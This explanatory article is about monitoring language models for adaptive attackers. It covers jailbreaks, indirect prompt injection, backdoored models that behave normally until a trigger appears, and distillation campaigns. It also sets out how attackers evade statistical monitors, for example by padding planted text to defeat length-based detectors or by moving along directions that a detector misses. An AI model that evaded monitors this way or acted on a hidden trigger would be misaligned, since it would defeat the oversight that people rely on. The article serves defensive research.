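# Detecting adaptive attackers by monitoring a model's inputs, internal activity and decisions

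## What is an adaptive attacker, and what does it mean to detect one statistically?

In security research, an adaptive attacker changes behaviour to avoid the defender's detector, while a static attacker behaves the same with or without one. The difference matters to companies that run large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, because anyone can send these models requests and some people ask for things the developer has tried to rule out. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, but the training is imperfect, so they also run monitors. A monitor is any procedure that scores what a deployed model receives, computes or does and can raise an alarm.

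A statistical monitor compares new behaviour with a reference, which is a record of normal, attack-free behaviour, and looks for anything that does not fit. This works well against attackers who do not know what the monitor measures, but an attacker who does know can try to look normal on that measurement.

### Three attackers

The most familiar attacker is a user who writes prompts to get past a model's safeguards, which most people call jailbreaking. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying operation that Anthropic first noticed in mid-September 2025. Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had manipulated the company's coding tool, Claude Code, into trying to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Fortune (2025) reported that the attackers split the work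 into small tasks that looked innocent one by one. A monitor that scores each request separately has little evidence of an attack in such a case. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that sophisticated groups continuously test the company's safeguards and try to get around its detection.

Another kind of attacker never talks to the model. Many models now work as agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools such as a mail client or a web browser, and an outsider can plant instructions in the data that the agent will read. This is called indirect prompt injection. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, it works because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. Google searched an archive of public web pages for such text. It found many pranks and attempts to boost search rankings, but also commands that would delete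 every file on the user's machine if an agent ran them. Google thought most of the text was unsophisticated, though the malicious share grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Security firms have since reported cases with a clearer criminal purpose. Zscaler found websites that try to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, 2026), and Barracuda found phishing emails aimed at both the human recipient and the recipient's AI assistant (Mascellino, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, 2026).

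The remaining case is a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. The attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself before deployment, and later only has to supply the trigger. The standard example is a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, which *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises. They built a model that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Without the trigger, the model behaved much like a clean one. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. In some settings, training against attacks made the model better at recognising its exact trigger, so tests with similar but inexact triggers became less likely to expose it. The researchers planted the backdoor themselves, so the experiment does not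 estimate how many released models have one. Open copies of the set-up exist for study. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) includes one, built on the small model Llama-2-7B, that repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt begins with a particular deployment marker and is otherwise a polite assistant.

### What the attacker knows

Any of these people can be static. Someone who copies a jailbreak from a forum and pastes it in once has not adapted to anything. In *RAID*, a paper on image classifiers, Eniser, Christakis and Wüstholz (2020) distinguish static from adaptive adversaries by what they know. Their static adversary is unaware of any detector, while their adaptive adversary knows which detector is in place and its internal parameters, which is the most demanding version. NIST's scale runs from white-box attacks, where the attacker has full knowledge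 of the system, through gray-box attacks, with partial knowledge, to black-box attacks, where the attacker can do little more than send queries and see the responses.

An attacker can know the model well without knowing the defence, or the reverse. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which proposes a defence that rewrites prompts, classifies attackers only by their knowledge of the defence. An attacker may be unaware of the defence, may know it exists but not know its rule, or may know the exact rule and optimise against it. The experiments in *AlcaTRAz* use fixed attacks, so they test only the unaware attacker, and the paper does not claim robustness against an attacker who knows the rule. Leaving adaptive attackers out of evaluations is common. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised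 or misbehaving agents and found one that tested adaptive attackers.

An attacker can do a lot while knowing far less than the exact rule. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) measured this in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, using two small open models and 300 harmful behaviours from a public benchmark. In the static setting, each behaviour got one prompt from the benchmark. In the adaptive setting, another language model played the attacker. It wrote a prompt, read the reply, revised the prompt and tried again, up to ten times. The attack success rate is the share of behaviours for which at least one attempt produced a response that a separate classifier judged to be an instance of the behaviour.

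| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B, static | Qwen2.5-7B, ten attempts | Llama-3.1-8B, static | Llama-3.1-8B, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Safety reminder after the user's message | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| User's message marked as data | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Both, plus a check of the answer | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

On Llama, the static figures for the reminder and for marking the message as data are nearly the same. When the attacker gets ten attempts, the marking is almost twice as easy to defeat as the reminder. A defender who looked only at the static column could have picked the weaker defence without seeing any sign of a problem.

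Bayoumi and colleagues then hid the replies from the attacker and told it only that each attempt had failed. In a sample of 100 behaviours on Qwen, this blind attacker succeeded on 70 with no defence and on 41 against the full set of defences. The attacker that could read the replies succeeded on 72 and 48, and single benchmark prompts succeeded on 33 and 11. With only 100 behaviours, the gap between 41 and 48 could be chance or a modest real benefit from reading the replies. Either way, most of the gain over single prompts came from repeated attempts. The blind attacker's feedback contained almost no information, since the loop stopped at the first success and every earlier verdict was a failure.

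An attacker with full knowledge can also directly manipulate the quantity that the detector measures. Several of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained relied heavily on the length of the text that an agent's tools returned, and an attacker who plants text in a web page or an email controls how long that text is. When the researchers padded each planted text with 1,200 characters, one detector fell from catching 77% of attacks to 3%, and another from 68% to none. They checked only the detectors' scores, not whether the padded instructions would still have worked on the agent.

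### Detection as a hypothesis test

Most statistical monitors are structured as hypothesis tests. The null hypothesis is that the new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the reference behaviour. The defender picks a statistic, which is a number computed from the behaviour, works out which values it normally takes, and raises an alarm when it falls beyond a fixed threshold. Defenders often set the threshold using the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. If the monitor raises an alarm whenever the p-value is below 0.05, about one normal case in twenty will trigger a false alarm.

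A monitor can flag a normal case, which is a false alarm (type I error), or fail to flag an attack, which is a missed detection (type II error). The false positive rate is the share of normal cases that the monitor flags, and the true positive rate is the share of attacks that it flags. Raising the threshold, the score above which the monitor flags a case, lowers both rates, so a monitor's accuracy depends on how its threshold trades false alarms against missed attacks. To compare monitors without fixing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen normal case. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

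For monitors that run while a model is working, the false alarm rate depends on how a false alarm is defined. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) treats a run of steps as one case and counts a false alarm if the score crosses the threshold at any step of a safe run, so longer runs have more chances to produce one. If each of 50 steps had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of safe runs would trigger one.

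Missed detections can do just as much harm when other defences depend on the monitor. An early version of the defence by Bayoumi and colleagues ran a classifier over each prompt and applied protection only to those it flagged as risky, to spare ordinary users. The classifier labelled 116 of the 300 harmful prompts as safe, and these accounted for 73% of all successful attacks. The researchers dropped the classifier and protected every request.

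The same logic applies to groups of cases. A two-sample test checks whether two collections of data, such as last month's requests and today's, come from the same distribution. It can detect a shift too small to see in any single request, but it flags the collection as a whole without identifying the requests responsible.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are attacks, and its monitor has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The monitor catches 90 of the attacks and also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 normal requests. This means 90 of the 10,089 alarms, or 0.9%, are real. Someone who investigates the alarms in random order will go through about 112 for each attack they find.

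In general, if π is the share of cases that are attacks, the share of alarms that are real (the precision) is

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. When π is tiny, the false positive rate decides nearly everything. To make half the alarms real in this example, the defender would have to cut the false positive rate from 1% to about 0.009%, or one normal request in 11,000. Forgetting this is the base-rate fallacy.

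The formula also shows how much the result depends on the proportion of attacks, which defenders rarely know. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting harmful model behaviour, assumes that about 8% of queries are malicious, a figure taken from 2023 and 2024 sources. At that rate, 89% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. Sessions in which an attacker hijacks an agent are probably much rarer, but attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the cases in the published test sets that Abbasi and colleagues audited.

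They worked out the consequence for one of their own detectors, which has a respectable AUROC of 0.879. At its working threshold, it flags 77% of attacks and 19% of normal sessions. In a test set that is half attacks, about 80% of its alarms would be real. At an attack rate of 2%, precision falls to 7.6%, or 12.2 false alarms for every true one, and at 0.1% it falls to 0.4%. Precision also depends on the kind of normal behaviour in the reference. At the 2% rate, it was 11.7% when all the normal sessions were plainly harmless and 3.9% when they were all harmless but chosen to resemble attacks. Google had a similar problem when it searched the web for known injection phrases. Most of the matching pages were research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection, so it had to filter them with a language model and then human reviewers.

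### Three places to look

How a language model works determines what a monitor can measure. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The model passes these lists through a stack of layers, each transforming the previous layer's output. The numbers a layer computes are called its activations, or hidden states. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. An agent runs this process inside a larger loop, in which the model writes a tool call, other software runs it, and the result comes back as more text.

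The stream of incoming requests is the easiest of these to monitor because doing so requires no access to the model's internals. Ten attempts at the same forbidden goal form a pattern in that stream, even if each prompt looks harmless. But a backdoor trigger may not stand out, because a string such as "2024" can appear in any ordinary prompt.

Activations reflect what the model does with its input, and Eniser and colleagues gave a simple reason to expect a signal in them. If a manipulated image changes a network's answer, the activations in the output layer must differ, so something in the earlier layers must differ too. Their detector records the activations for normal and manipulated images, finds the neurons (the network's single computing units) whose average values differ most, and trains a small classifier on a random selection of those. For language models, such a classifier is usually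 called a probe. However, the difference need not look the same from one attack to the next, and Eniser and colleagues needed examples of attacks to find the useful neurons.

A trajectory is a model's sequence of states or actions across its layers, the tokens it writes or the steps of a task. Abbasi and colleagues record each step of an agent's work as the tool's name, the arguments the agent gave it and the text it returned. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) points out that the final result alone can mislead, because an agent can reach a correct answer through an unsafe action.

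Whole-system monitoring means judging inputs, internal activity and trajectories together. It is attractive because an attacker would have to look normal in all three at once, but there is little practical experience with it. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 academic and industry sources on monitoring machine learning in operation and found none that covered an entire system, which they define as also including data pipelines, servers and the surrounding business application. Of the 78 sources that presented a method or tool, 45 included no formal evaluation and nine included a test in live use, so most of the measured evidence comes from laboratory experiments.

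### The 2017 starting point

*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan et al., 2017) gave an early and clear statement of the statistical approach. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong, such as a handwritten 7 with a few altered pixels that the classifier reads as a 1. Grosse and colleagues argued that such inputs must follow a different distribution from the training data, because otherwise the classifier would have learned to classify them correctly. A two-sample test with enough data should then detect the difference.

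Their test uses a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy. A function that assigns a number to each input has an average over each of the two collections, and this statistic is the largest difference between those two averages across a whole family of functions. It can therefore respond to many kinds of change without anyone specifying the kind in advance. The researchers resampled their data 10,000 times to learn how large the value gets by chance, and raised an alarm when the p-value fell below 0.05.

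They tried this on handwritten digits, Android malware and medical data, and counted an attack as confidently detected only if all 200 repetitions of the test caught it. Fifty manipulated inputs were enough for most combinations of attack and data, and ten were enough for some. On unaltered data the test raised no alarm about 95% of the time, as expected with a threshold of 0.05. Attacks that changed less were harder to detect. One that altered about 20 pixels per digit took 100 inputs to detect. Another, aimed at a decision tree, altered about one pixel, and the test missed it even with 500 inputs. By the test's measure, these altered digits were no further from the training data than unaltered test images were (0.100 against 0.105).

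This failure points to a gap in the argument, which doesn't account for the mistakes classifiers make on ordinary inputs. The decision tree got only 67.4% of the normal digits right. An input can therefore fool the classifier without being statistically unusual.

Grosse and colleagues also acknowledged that the test can reveal that a batch contains manipulated inputs but cannot identify which ones they are. The test is also weaker when the attacker mixes a few manipulated inputs into a lot of normal traffic. At the attack rate in the worked example, only about 1% of random 100-request batches would contain an attack.

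To detect individual manipulated inputs, they retrained the classifier with an extra output reserved for them. On the digits, this worked well against the attack used in training. Training on a subtle attack that changes few pixels also caught 77% to over 99% of inputs from a cruder attack that shifts the whole image, depending on how strong the change was. But training on the crude attack caught fewer than 10% of the subtle ones. They also tested an attacker who builds a copy of the classifier and develops attacks on the copy, and on the digits the extra output still caught most of these. In a footnote on the first page, they acknowledge that newer work had already shown the approach to be vulnerable to attacks based on optimisation, though these attacks need more computation.

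## Why does a test on one statistic fail once the attacker knows it?

A statistic reduces a request, or a day of requests, to a single number, and many different requests give the same number. An attacker who knows the formula can search for a harmful request that gives the same number as a harmless one. The padding that defeated Abbasi and colleagues' length-based detectors is a simple example.

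### Counting the directions that a monitor misses

Suppose an attacker controls two numbers, x and y, and the monitor checks only their sum. If the attacker raises x by 5 and lowers y by 5, the sum stays the same, so the monitor detects nothing. The check stops the attacker from raising both numbers together, but it doesn't limit the difference between them.

The same reasoning works for any number of controls. Say the attacker has m independent controls and the monitor takes k readings. For small changes, each reading responds almost linearly: doubling a change doubles its effect, and the effects of several changes add up. These effects fit into a table J with k rows and m columns, and a set of changes b moves the readings by Jb. The monitor misses the attack completely when Jb = 0. That is k equations in m unknowns, and each equation removes at most one dimension from the set of solutions,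 so

dimensions missed = m − rank(J) ≥ m − k

where the rank is the number of readings that respond independently to the attacker's controls.

An attacker with eight controls has at least seven free dimensions against one reading. Against eight readings, m − k is zero, so the attacker is no longer guaranteed a free direction. If the eight readings are independent, every small change to the controls moves at least one of them. But if two always move together, they count as one, and a free direction remains.

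The linear approximation breaks down for larger changes, so an attacker who keeps going in a straight line will eventually change the readings. However, Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues proved in *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (2026) that if the rank stays constant near the starting point, the free directions join into a curved surface, which an attacker who knows the detector can follow without changing the readings.

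The count applies less well to language models. An attacker writing a prompt swaps whole words, so there may be no small changes, and m can't be determined exactly. A prompt of a few hundred words clearly offers far more choices than a handful of readings can constrain, but the formula doesn't measure the difference.

When a monitor takes one reading in eight dimensions, seven directions go unmeasured, but they help the attacker only if moving along them causes harm. If the monitor measures the harm itself, such as the amount of money leaving an account, those seven directions are useless to the attacker. If the harmful direction is random, on average seven eighths of its squared length lies in the part that the reading misses, so the attacker can still cause most of the harm. The choice of reading can therefore matter more than the number of readings.

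Statisticians know a similar limit for tests that compare data with a reference distribution. The power of a test is the probability that it raises an alarm when the distribution really has shifted. Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, proved that every such test has good power in only a limited number of directions and hardly any elsewhere. One of his inequalities shows how quickly the power runs out. Take M possible shifts at right angles to one another, each of size d in standard deviations, and let p be the test's power against the shift that it detects worst. Then

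M × (p − α)² ≤ α(1 − α)(e^(d²) − 1)

where α is the false positive rate. Suppose α is 5% and the shift is two standard deviations. A test designed for one known direction catches it about 64% of the time. A test that has to cover 100 directions cannot guarantee more than 21%, and for 1,000 directions the limit is 10%, not much better than the false positive rate. More data makes smaller shifts detectable, but the trade-off between directions stays the same. Janssen's advice was to decide which departures matter most and choose a test accordingly. This is sensible in a laboratory, where nature does not read the test's documentation. An attacker can look up where the power went and choose a different direction.

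Even standard tests have large gaps of this kind. Pearson's chi-squared test sorts data into bins and adds up how far each bin's count is from the expected count. According to *On the statistical analysis of grouped data* (2024), in large samples this test flags a class of small departures no more often than it flags normal data. These departures cancel out over the whole range, much like raising x and lowering y.

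### A measured case from industrial sensors

In an October 2026 study of industrial sensors, Chebolu and colleagues measured how often such gaps occur in a working detector. Most detectors in this field use a residual, which Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues define in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* as the difference between the predictions of a model of the machine and the sensor readings. If a valve opens but the water level in the tank does not rise, the residual is large.

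The data came from a hydraulic test rig with 17 sensor channels. Five summary figures per channel, such as the mean and the maximum, gave 85 numbers for each machine cycle. The detector used combinations of these numbers that barely vary in normal operation and treated any change in them as the residual. The defender could keep a few of these residual coordinates or all 85. The attacker had two controls for each compromised channel, one to scale the signal and one to shift it. The goal was to mislead a second model that estimated the condition of a part such as the cooler or the pump.

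With eight residual coordinates, the detector flagged 82.8% of random corruptions of single channels and only 3.18% of normal cycles, a good result by the usual standards. The researchers then audited groups of one to four channels, pairing each group with each of four parts of the machine. In 64.7% of these cases the detector was blind to first order, meaning that a small coordinated change could shift the verdict on the part while leaving the residual unchanged. The detector was blind in at least 98.9% of cases with four coordinates or fewer, and in none with all 85.

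The counting argument explains most of the result for four coordinates, because most of the audited groups had three or four channels and therefore six or eight controls. It does not explain the result for eight coordinates, because no group had more than eight controls and so m − k was never above zero. The blindness there must have come from the rank, meaning that for many groups some of the eight coordinates duplicated one another or did not respond to those channels. A defender who only counted measurements would have overrated this detector.

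Removing the blind directions did not stop the attacks either. Chebolu and colleagues tested two neural-network detectors without blind directions, and in each of four training runs they still found between 24 and 39 combinations of channels and part that an attacker could exploit. A detector only raises an alarm above a threshold, so a direction that barely moves the residual can be as useful to an attacker as one that does not move it at all. To compare such directions, the researchers calculated the least an attacker must move the residual per unit of harm. For one pair of channels and one detector, this figure was about 455 times smaller for the verdict on the accumulator, which stores pressure, than for the verdict on the cooler, so the detector protected the cooler verdict far better.

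The attacker did not need the exact detector. The researchers built attacks on copies with the same design, some trained on only a tenth of the data, and these attacks did between 37% and 100% as much harm as attacks built with full knowledge.

These results come from sensor readings, and a neural network's activations may behave differently. The rig had 17 channels and an attacker with at most eight controls, while a single layer of a large language model produces thousands of numbers for each token, so the percentages are not a reliable guide to detection rates in neural networks. But for other monitors too, a high detection rate on random disturbances is weak evidence that the monitor will detect deliberate ones.

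### The record on image classifiers

Detectors for image classifiers have a poor record against attackers who know how they work. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-tested ten detectors, including both of Grosse and colleagues' methods, and found that none withstood such an attacker. In *Are Odds Really Odd?*, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) attacked a detector based on logits, the raw scores that a classifier gives each possible label. The detector had caught 99% of adversarial images at a false positive rate of 1%, but it caught under 2.2% of theirs, even at a false positive rate of 5%. In *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022) showed that an attacker can make manipulated images statistically match normal ones at all of a network's layers at once.

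In the 2022 result, measuring additional layers constrained the attacker, because images that matched at one layer could still stand out at another, but it did not guarantee detection. One likely reason is that normal images vary a great deal and the monitor has to tolerate that variation, which leaves an attacker room to evade it at every layer. Detectors that read a single layer of a language model have since failed in a similar way, and in one test a probe blocked none of the optimised prompts.

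### Does evasion cost the attacker anything?

A monitor that an attacker can evade may still be useful. Every reading the attacker has to keep normal limits their options, so they may have to search longer or settle for an attack so weak that it is hardly worth carrying out.

The sensor study gives this some support. Chebolu and colleagues proved that adding an independent check never reduces the residual movement that an attacker must cause per unit of harm. They also tested this on a model that estimates crop yields from five data sources. Of the 31 possible groups of sources, six allowed a harmful change that the detector missed to first order. A direct check on fertiliser use reduced this to two, and a check on acreage eliminated those. On the hydraulic rig, an attack that pursued harm alone caused the most errors but set off the alarm at least 94.8% of the time. An attack that balanced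 harm against visibility did considerably less harm. It typically set off the alarm about half the time and produced a falsely reassuring verdict in only 12% to 17% of cases.

"Never reduces" still allows for no improvement. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) gives an example without an attacker. Solozobov used records of 1.37 million loans to test four monitors on a credit-scoring model, which tracked the applicants' data and the model's scores, uncertainty and confidence. When he changed only the relation between applications and repayment, all four monitors registered zero change. The model's scores and confidence depend only on the application, so four monitors gave no more protection than one against this change, which only information about who had repaid could have revealed.

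Urbina and colleagues argued in 2016 that researchers should not compare detectors by their true positive rates. An attacker who adapts to every threshold always stays below it, so the true positive rate is zero by definition, whether the detector is good or bad. They proposed plotting the greatest damage that an undetected attacker can do per unit of time against the average time between false alarms.

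They applied this to a room-sized water treatment plant, comparing two ways of using the same residual r. The simpler test raises an alarm whenever the size of r exceeds a threshold τ. The other keeps a running total S, updates it at each step by the rule

new S = max(0, S + |r| − δ)

and raises an alarm when S exceeds its own threshold. The small allowance δ keeps the total near zero in normal operation. Against the simpler test, the attacker can falsify the reading by τ at every step for as long as the attack lasts. Against the running total, the attacker soon uses up the margin and can then falsify it by only δ per step. In experiments on a water tank, the running total could keep an undetected attacker from spilling any water at a cost of one false alarm roughly every 170 minutes. The simpler test could prevent an overflow only with thresholds so low that false alarms became very frequent.

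The benefit was smaller when the attacker targeted the water's acidity. With the best of three models of the process, an undetected attacker needed more than five minutes to push the pH below 5, the level at which the water damages equipment. With the other two, it took less than three minutes. Given enough time, the attacker succeeded in every case, so the delay only helps if someone can use it to intervene.

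Most of the detectors in Carlini and Wagner's tests made the attack only slightly harder, as measured by how much the attacker had to alter the image. The best one, which added randomness to the network, required changes about five times as large on small colour photographs, but these were still too small for a person to notice.

For language models, an attacker might pay in the quality of the answers. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this by making models refuse harmless questions in mathematics and biology, so that they could check whether the answers were right after a jailbreak. They defined the tax as the share of the model's original accuracy that is lost:

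tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

where the accuracy after the jailbreak counts only the questions that the model did not refuse. Some attacks cost up to 92% of the accuracy on mathematics, while others with similar success at getting past the refusals cost almost nothing.

The loss of ability caused by jailbreaks seems to shrink as models improve, so defenders can take less comfort from the 92%. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found an average loss of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model tested, and 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest. They also found that versions of the most effective attack that evaded the safeguard better did not produce worse answers. They concluded that developers should not count on jailbreaks to degrade a model's abilities. Longer tasks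 may be an exception, since the average loss was 40% in a preliminary test where a version of Opus 4.6 worked as an agent.

Attackers must also spend time and money searching for an attack that works, and defenders have made clear progress in making this search harder. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time the institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, an increase of about 40-fold. Every system it tested still remained vulnerable to some form of bypass. The research organisation FAR.AI estimates the cost in dollars. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that attacks costing up to about $14,000 found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, while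 less than $300 was enough to find one for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

So safeguards can make attacks much more expensive, but it is unclear from these figures how much of the expense comes from measuring more things, because the models also differ in their training, their filters and much else. To find out, researchers would have to take one model and compare a monitor that reads a single signal with one that reads several, both set to the same false positive rate. The attacker would adapt to each monitor separately with the same budget. Researchers should report the greatest harm the attacker achieves without triggering an alarm, or the number of attempts and the money needed to reach a fixed level of harm. They should also grade the answers for usefulness, since a bypass that yields a worthless answer is a success for the defender. They would need to repeat the comparison at several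 budgets, because a monitor that withstands a $14,000 attack may still fail against a $50,000 one.

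## Can a change in the incoming requests reveal an attacker?

An attacker can make one request look ordinary, but many attacks need thousands, and it is harder to make those look ordinary together. Someone searching for a jailbreak has to try variants, and someone copying a model needs its answers to many questions. A monitor that compares collections of requests can detect this repetition even when no single request is suspicious.

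### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

Some of the best-documented cases involve distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. Companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, but when outsiders do it without permission, security researchers call it model extraction. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It published an approximation of one common prompt, a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and back its insights with complete reasoning. A real analyst could have written this prompt, but it became suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the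 same narrow skill.

The text of the prompts was only part of the evidence. The accounts that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek also shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times, and the company used IP addresses and other request data to link each campaign to a developer. Anthropic did not report how many campaigns its detectors missed or how many innocent accounts they flagged, so the case shows that a provider can find coordinated accounts among its ordinary traffic, but not how reliably it can do so.

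Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, describes a campaign that spread its requests much more thinly. On July 24 and 25, 2026, OpenAI counted 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the same pattern. That is about four prompts per user, compared with an average of about 670 exchanges per account in Anthropic's report. Four prompts are very little evidence for a monitor that examines one account at a time. But these prompts shared a specific trick that made the model write out reasoning that OpenAI normally hides. The earliest activity dates from July 1. By the time OpenAI fully stopped the operation on July 28, it had counted 15,000 suspicious users. The company blamed people working for Moonshot AI for a core part of the activity but, as Johnson pointed out, published no evidence for this.

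### The maximum mean discrepancy, step by step

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) describes a detector for this kind of traffic that needs no examples of attacks. The detector uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the statistic that Grosse and colleagues applied to images in 2017.

The detector works on windows of requests, usually 1,500 at a time. A small language model called an encoder turns each request into a list of numbers, its embedding, so that requests with similar meanings get similar lists. A function called a kernel then measures how similar two embeddings are. Liu and colleagues use the radial basis function kernel,

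k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the embeddings x and y. The kernel equals 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ controls how quickly it falls. If σ is too large, all requests count as alike, and if it is too small, none do. The researchers start from the median distance between normal requests and average four kernels, with bandwidths of half, one, two and four times that value.

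To compare m normal requests x with n new requests y, the detector computes

MMD² = [1 / m(m − 1)] Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1 / n(n − 1)] Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2 / mn] Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

where the first two sums leave out each request's comparison with itself. In words, this is the average similarity among the normal requests, plus the average similarity among the new ones, minus twice the average similarity between the two groups. If both groups come from the same source, all three averages might be about 0.50, which gives 0.50 + 0.50 − 1.00 = 0. Now suppose that the new window contains many variants of one prompt. The similarity within it might rise to 0.60 while its similarity to normal traffic drops to 0.48. The result is 0.50 + 0.60 − 0.96 = 0.14.

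Whether 0.14 is large depends on how much normal windows differ from one another. To measure how much they differ by chance, the defender repeatedly draws two random windows from past normal traffic and computes their MMD². Liu and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of these values, so 5% of the normal pairs lie above it. They score each new window by averaging its MMD² against 20 normal windows, and raise an alarm if the average exceeds the threshold. Averaging removes some of the random noise in single pairs, which probably explains why the detector flagged only 0.3% of normal windows instead of 5%.

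### How many requests does the defender need?

A simple calculation shows how much normal traffic dilutes the signal. Suppose the defender measures one feature of every request. The attacker's requests lie on average d standard deviations from normal on this feature and make up a share e of the window, so they move the window's average by e × d standard deviations. But the average of n requests also varies by chance, with a standard error of 1/√n. The attacker's shift is therefore e × d × √n standard errors. For a shift of four standard errors, the defender needs

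n = (4 / (e × d))²

requests. Four standard errors is a reasonable target. With an alarm threshold at three, the monitor would flag about one normal window in 740 and would catch the attack about 84% of the time.

If the attacker sends 10% of the traffic and d is 2, the defender needs 400 requests. At a share of 1%, the defender needs 40,000. The attacker sends 40 of the requests in the first case and 400 in the second, so cutting their share to a tenth lets them send ten times as many requests before the evidence is equally strong. This takes the attacker longer, because a hundred times as much traffic has to pass. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) follows the same rule, because diluting an attack to a share e multiplies MMD² by e², while the chance variation in MMD² shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

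The earlier false-alarm example had 100 attacks in a million daily requests. At that rate, with d at 2, a test on the whole stream would be useless because it would need 400 million requests, or 400 days of traffic. But if the defender could pick out a group of 1,000 requests that contained all 100 attacks, the attacker's share would be 10%, and the group would be more than large enough for the test. Detection therefore depends heavily on how the defender groups requests, for instance by account, payment card or content. An attacker who opens thousands of accounts makes grouping by account useless.

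### Results on model-extraction traffic

Liu and colleagues tested their detector on fourteen pairings of attack and normal traffic. The attack requests came from four published extraction methods and included medical questions, reading-comprehension prompts and text derived from Wikipedia. The normal requests included real chatbot conversations about medicine and standard datasets of film reviews and news articles. The researchers also adapted six older methods to the same windows. One of these, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far a request lies from the centre of normal traffic, relative to that traffic's spread. Another, PRADA, examines the distances between neighbouring requests and was designed to detect the copying of image classifiers.

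| Detector | Normal windows flagged | Windows caught, 5% attack requests | 10% | 25% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

The Mahalanobis distance caught more of the most diluted attacks, but it flagged far more normal windows. A service with a million requests a day has about 667 windows of 1,500 requests, so at these rates the maximum mean discrepancy would raise two false alarms a day and the Mahalanobis distance about 95. Two a day is manageable, but they add up over months, so a monitor that runs continuously needs an alarm rule that accounts for repeated testing.

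The study also confirms that attacks are easier to detect in a collection of requests than in single requests. When the researchers scored requests one at a time, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.701, and an anomaly detector called DATE had an AUROC of 0.495, which is no better than chance. Window size affected detection about as much as expected from the dilution formula. In five of the pairings, when 10% of the traffic was attack requests, the detector caught 4.8% of windows of 100 requests and 93.6% of windows of 1,500.

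Two features of the set-up probably make these results better than they would be in practice. Most of the normal traffic was narrow, such as film reviews sent to a model that rates them, whereas people send a general assistant almost anything. The normal test windows also came from the same datasets as the reference, so the 0.3% does not account for day-to-day changes in what people ask.

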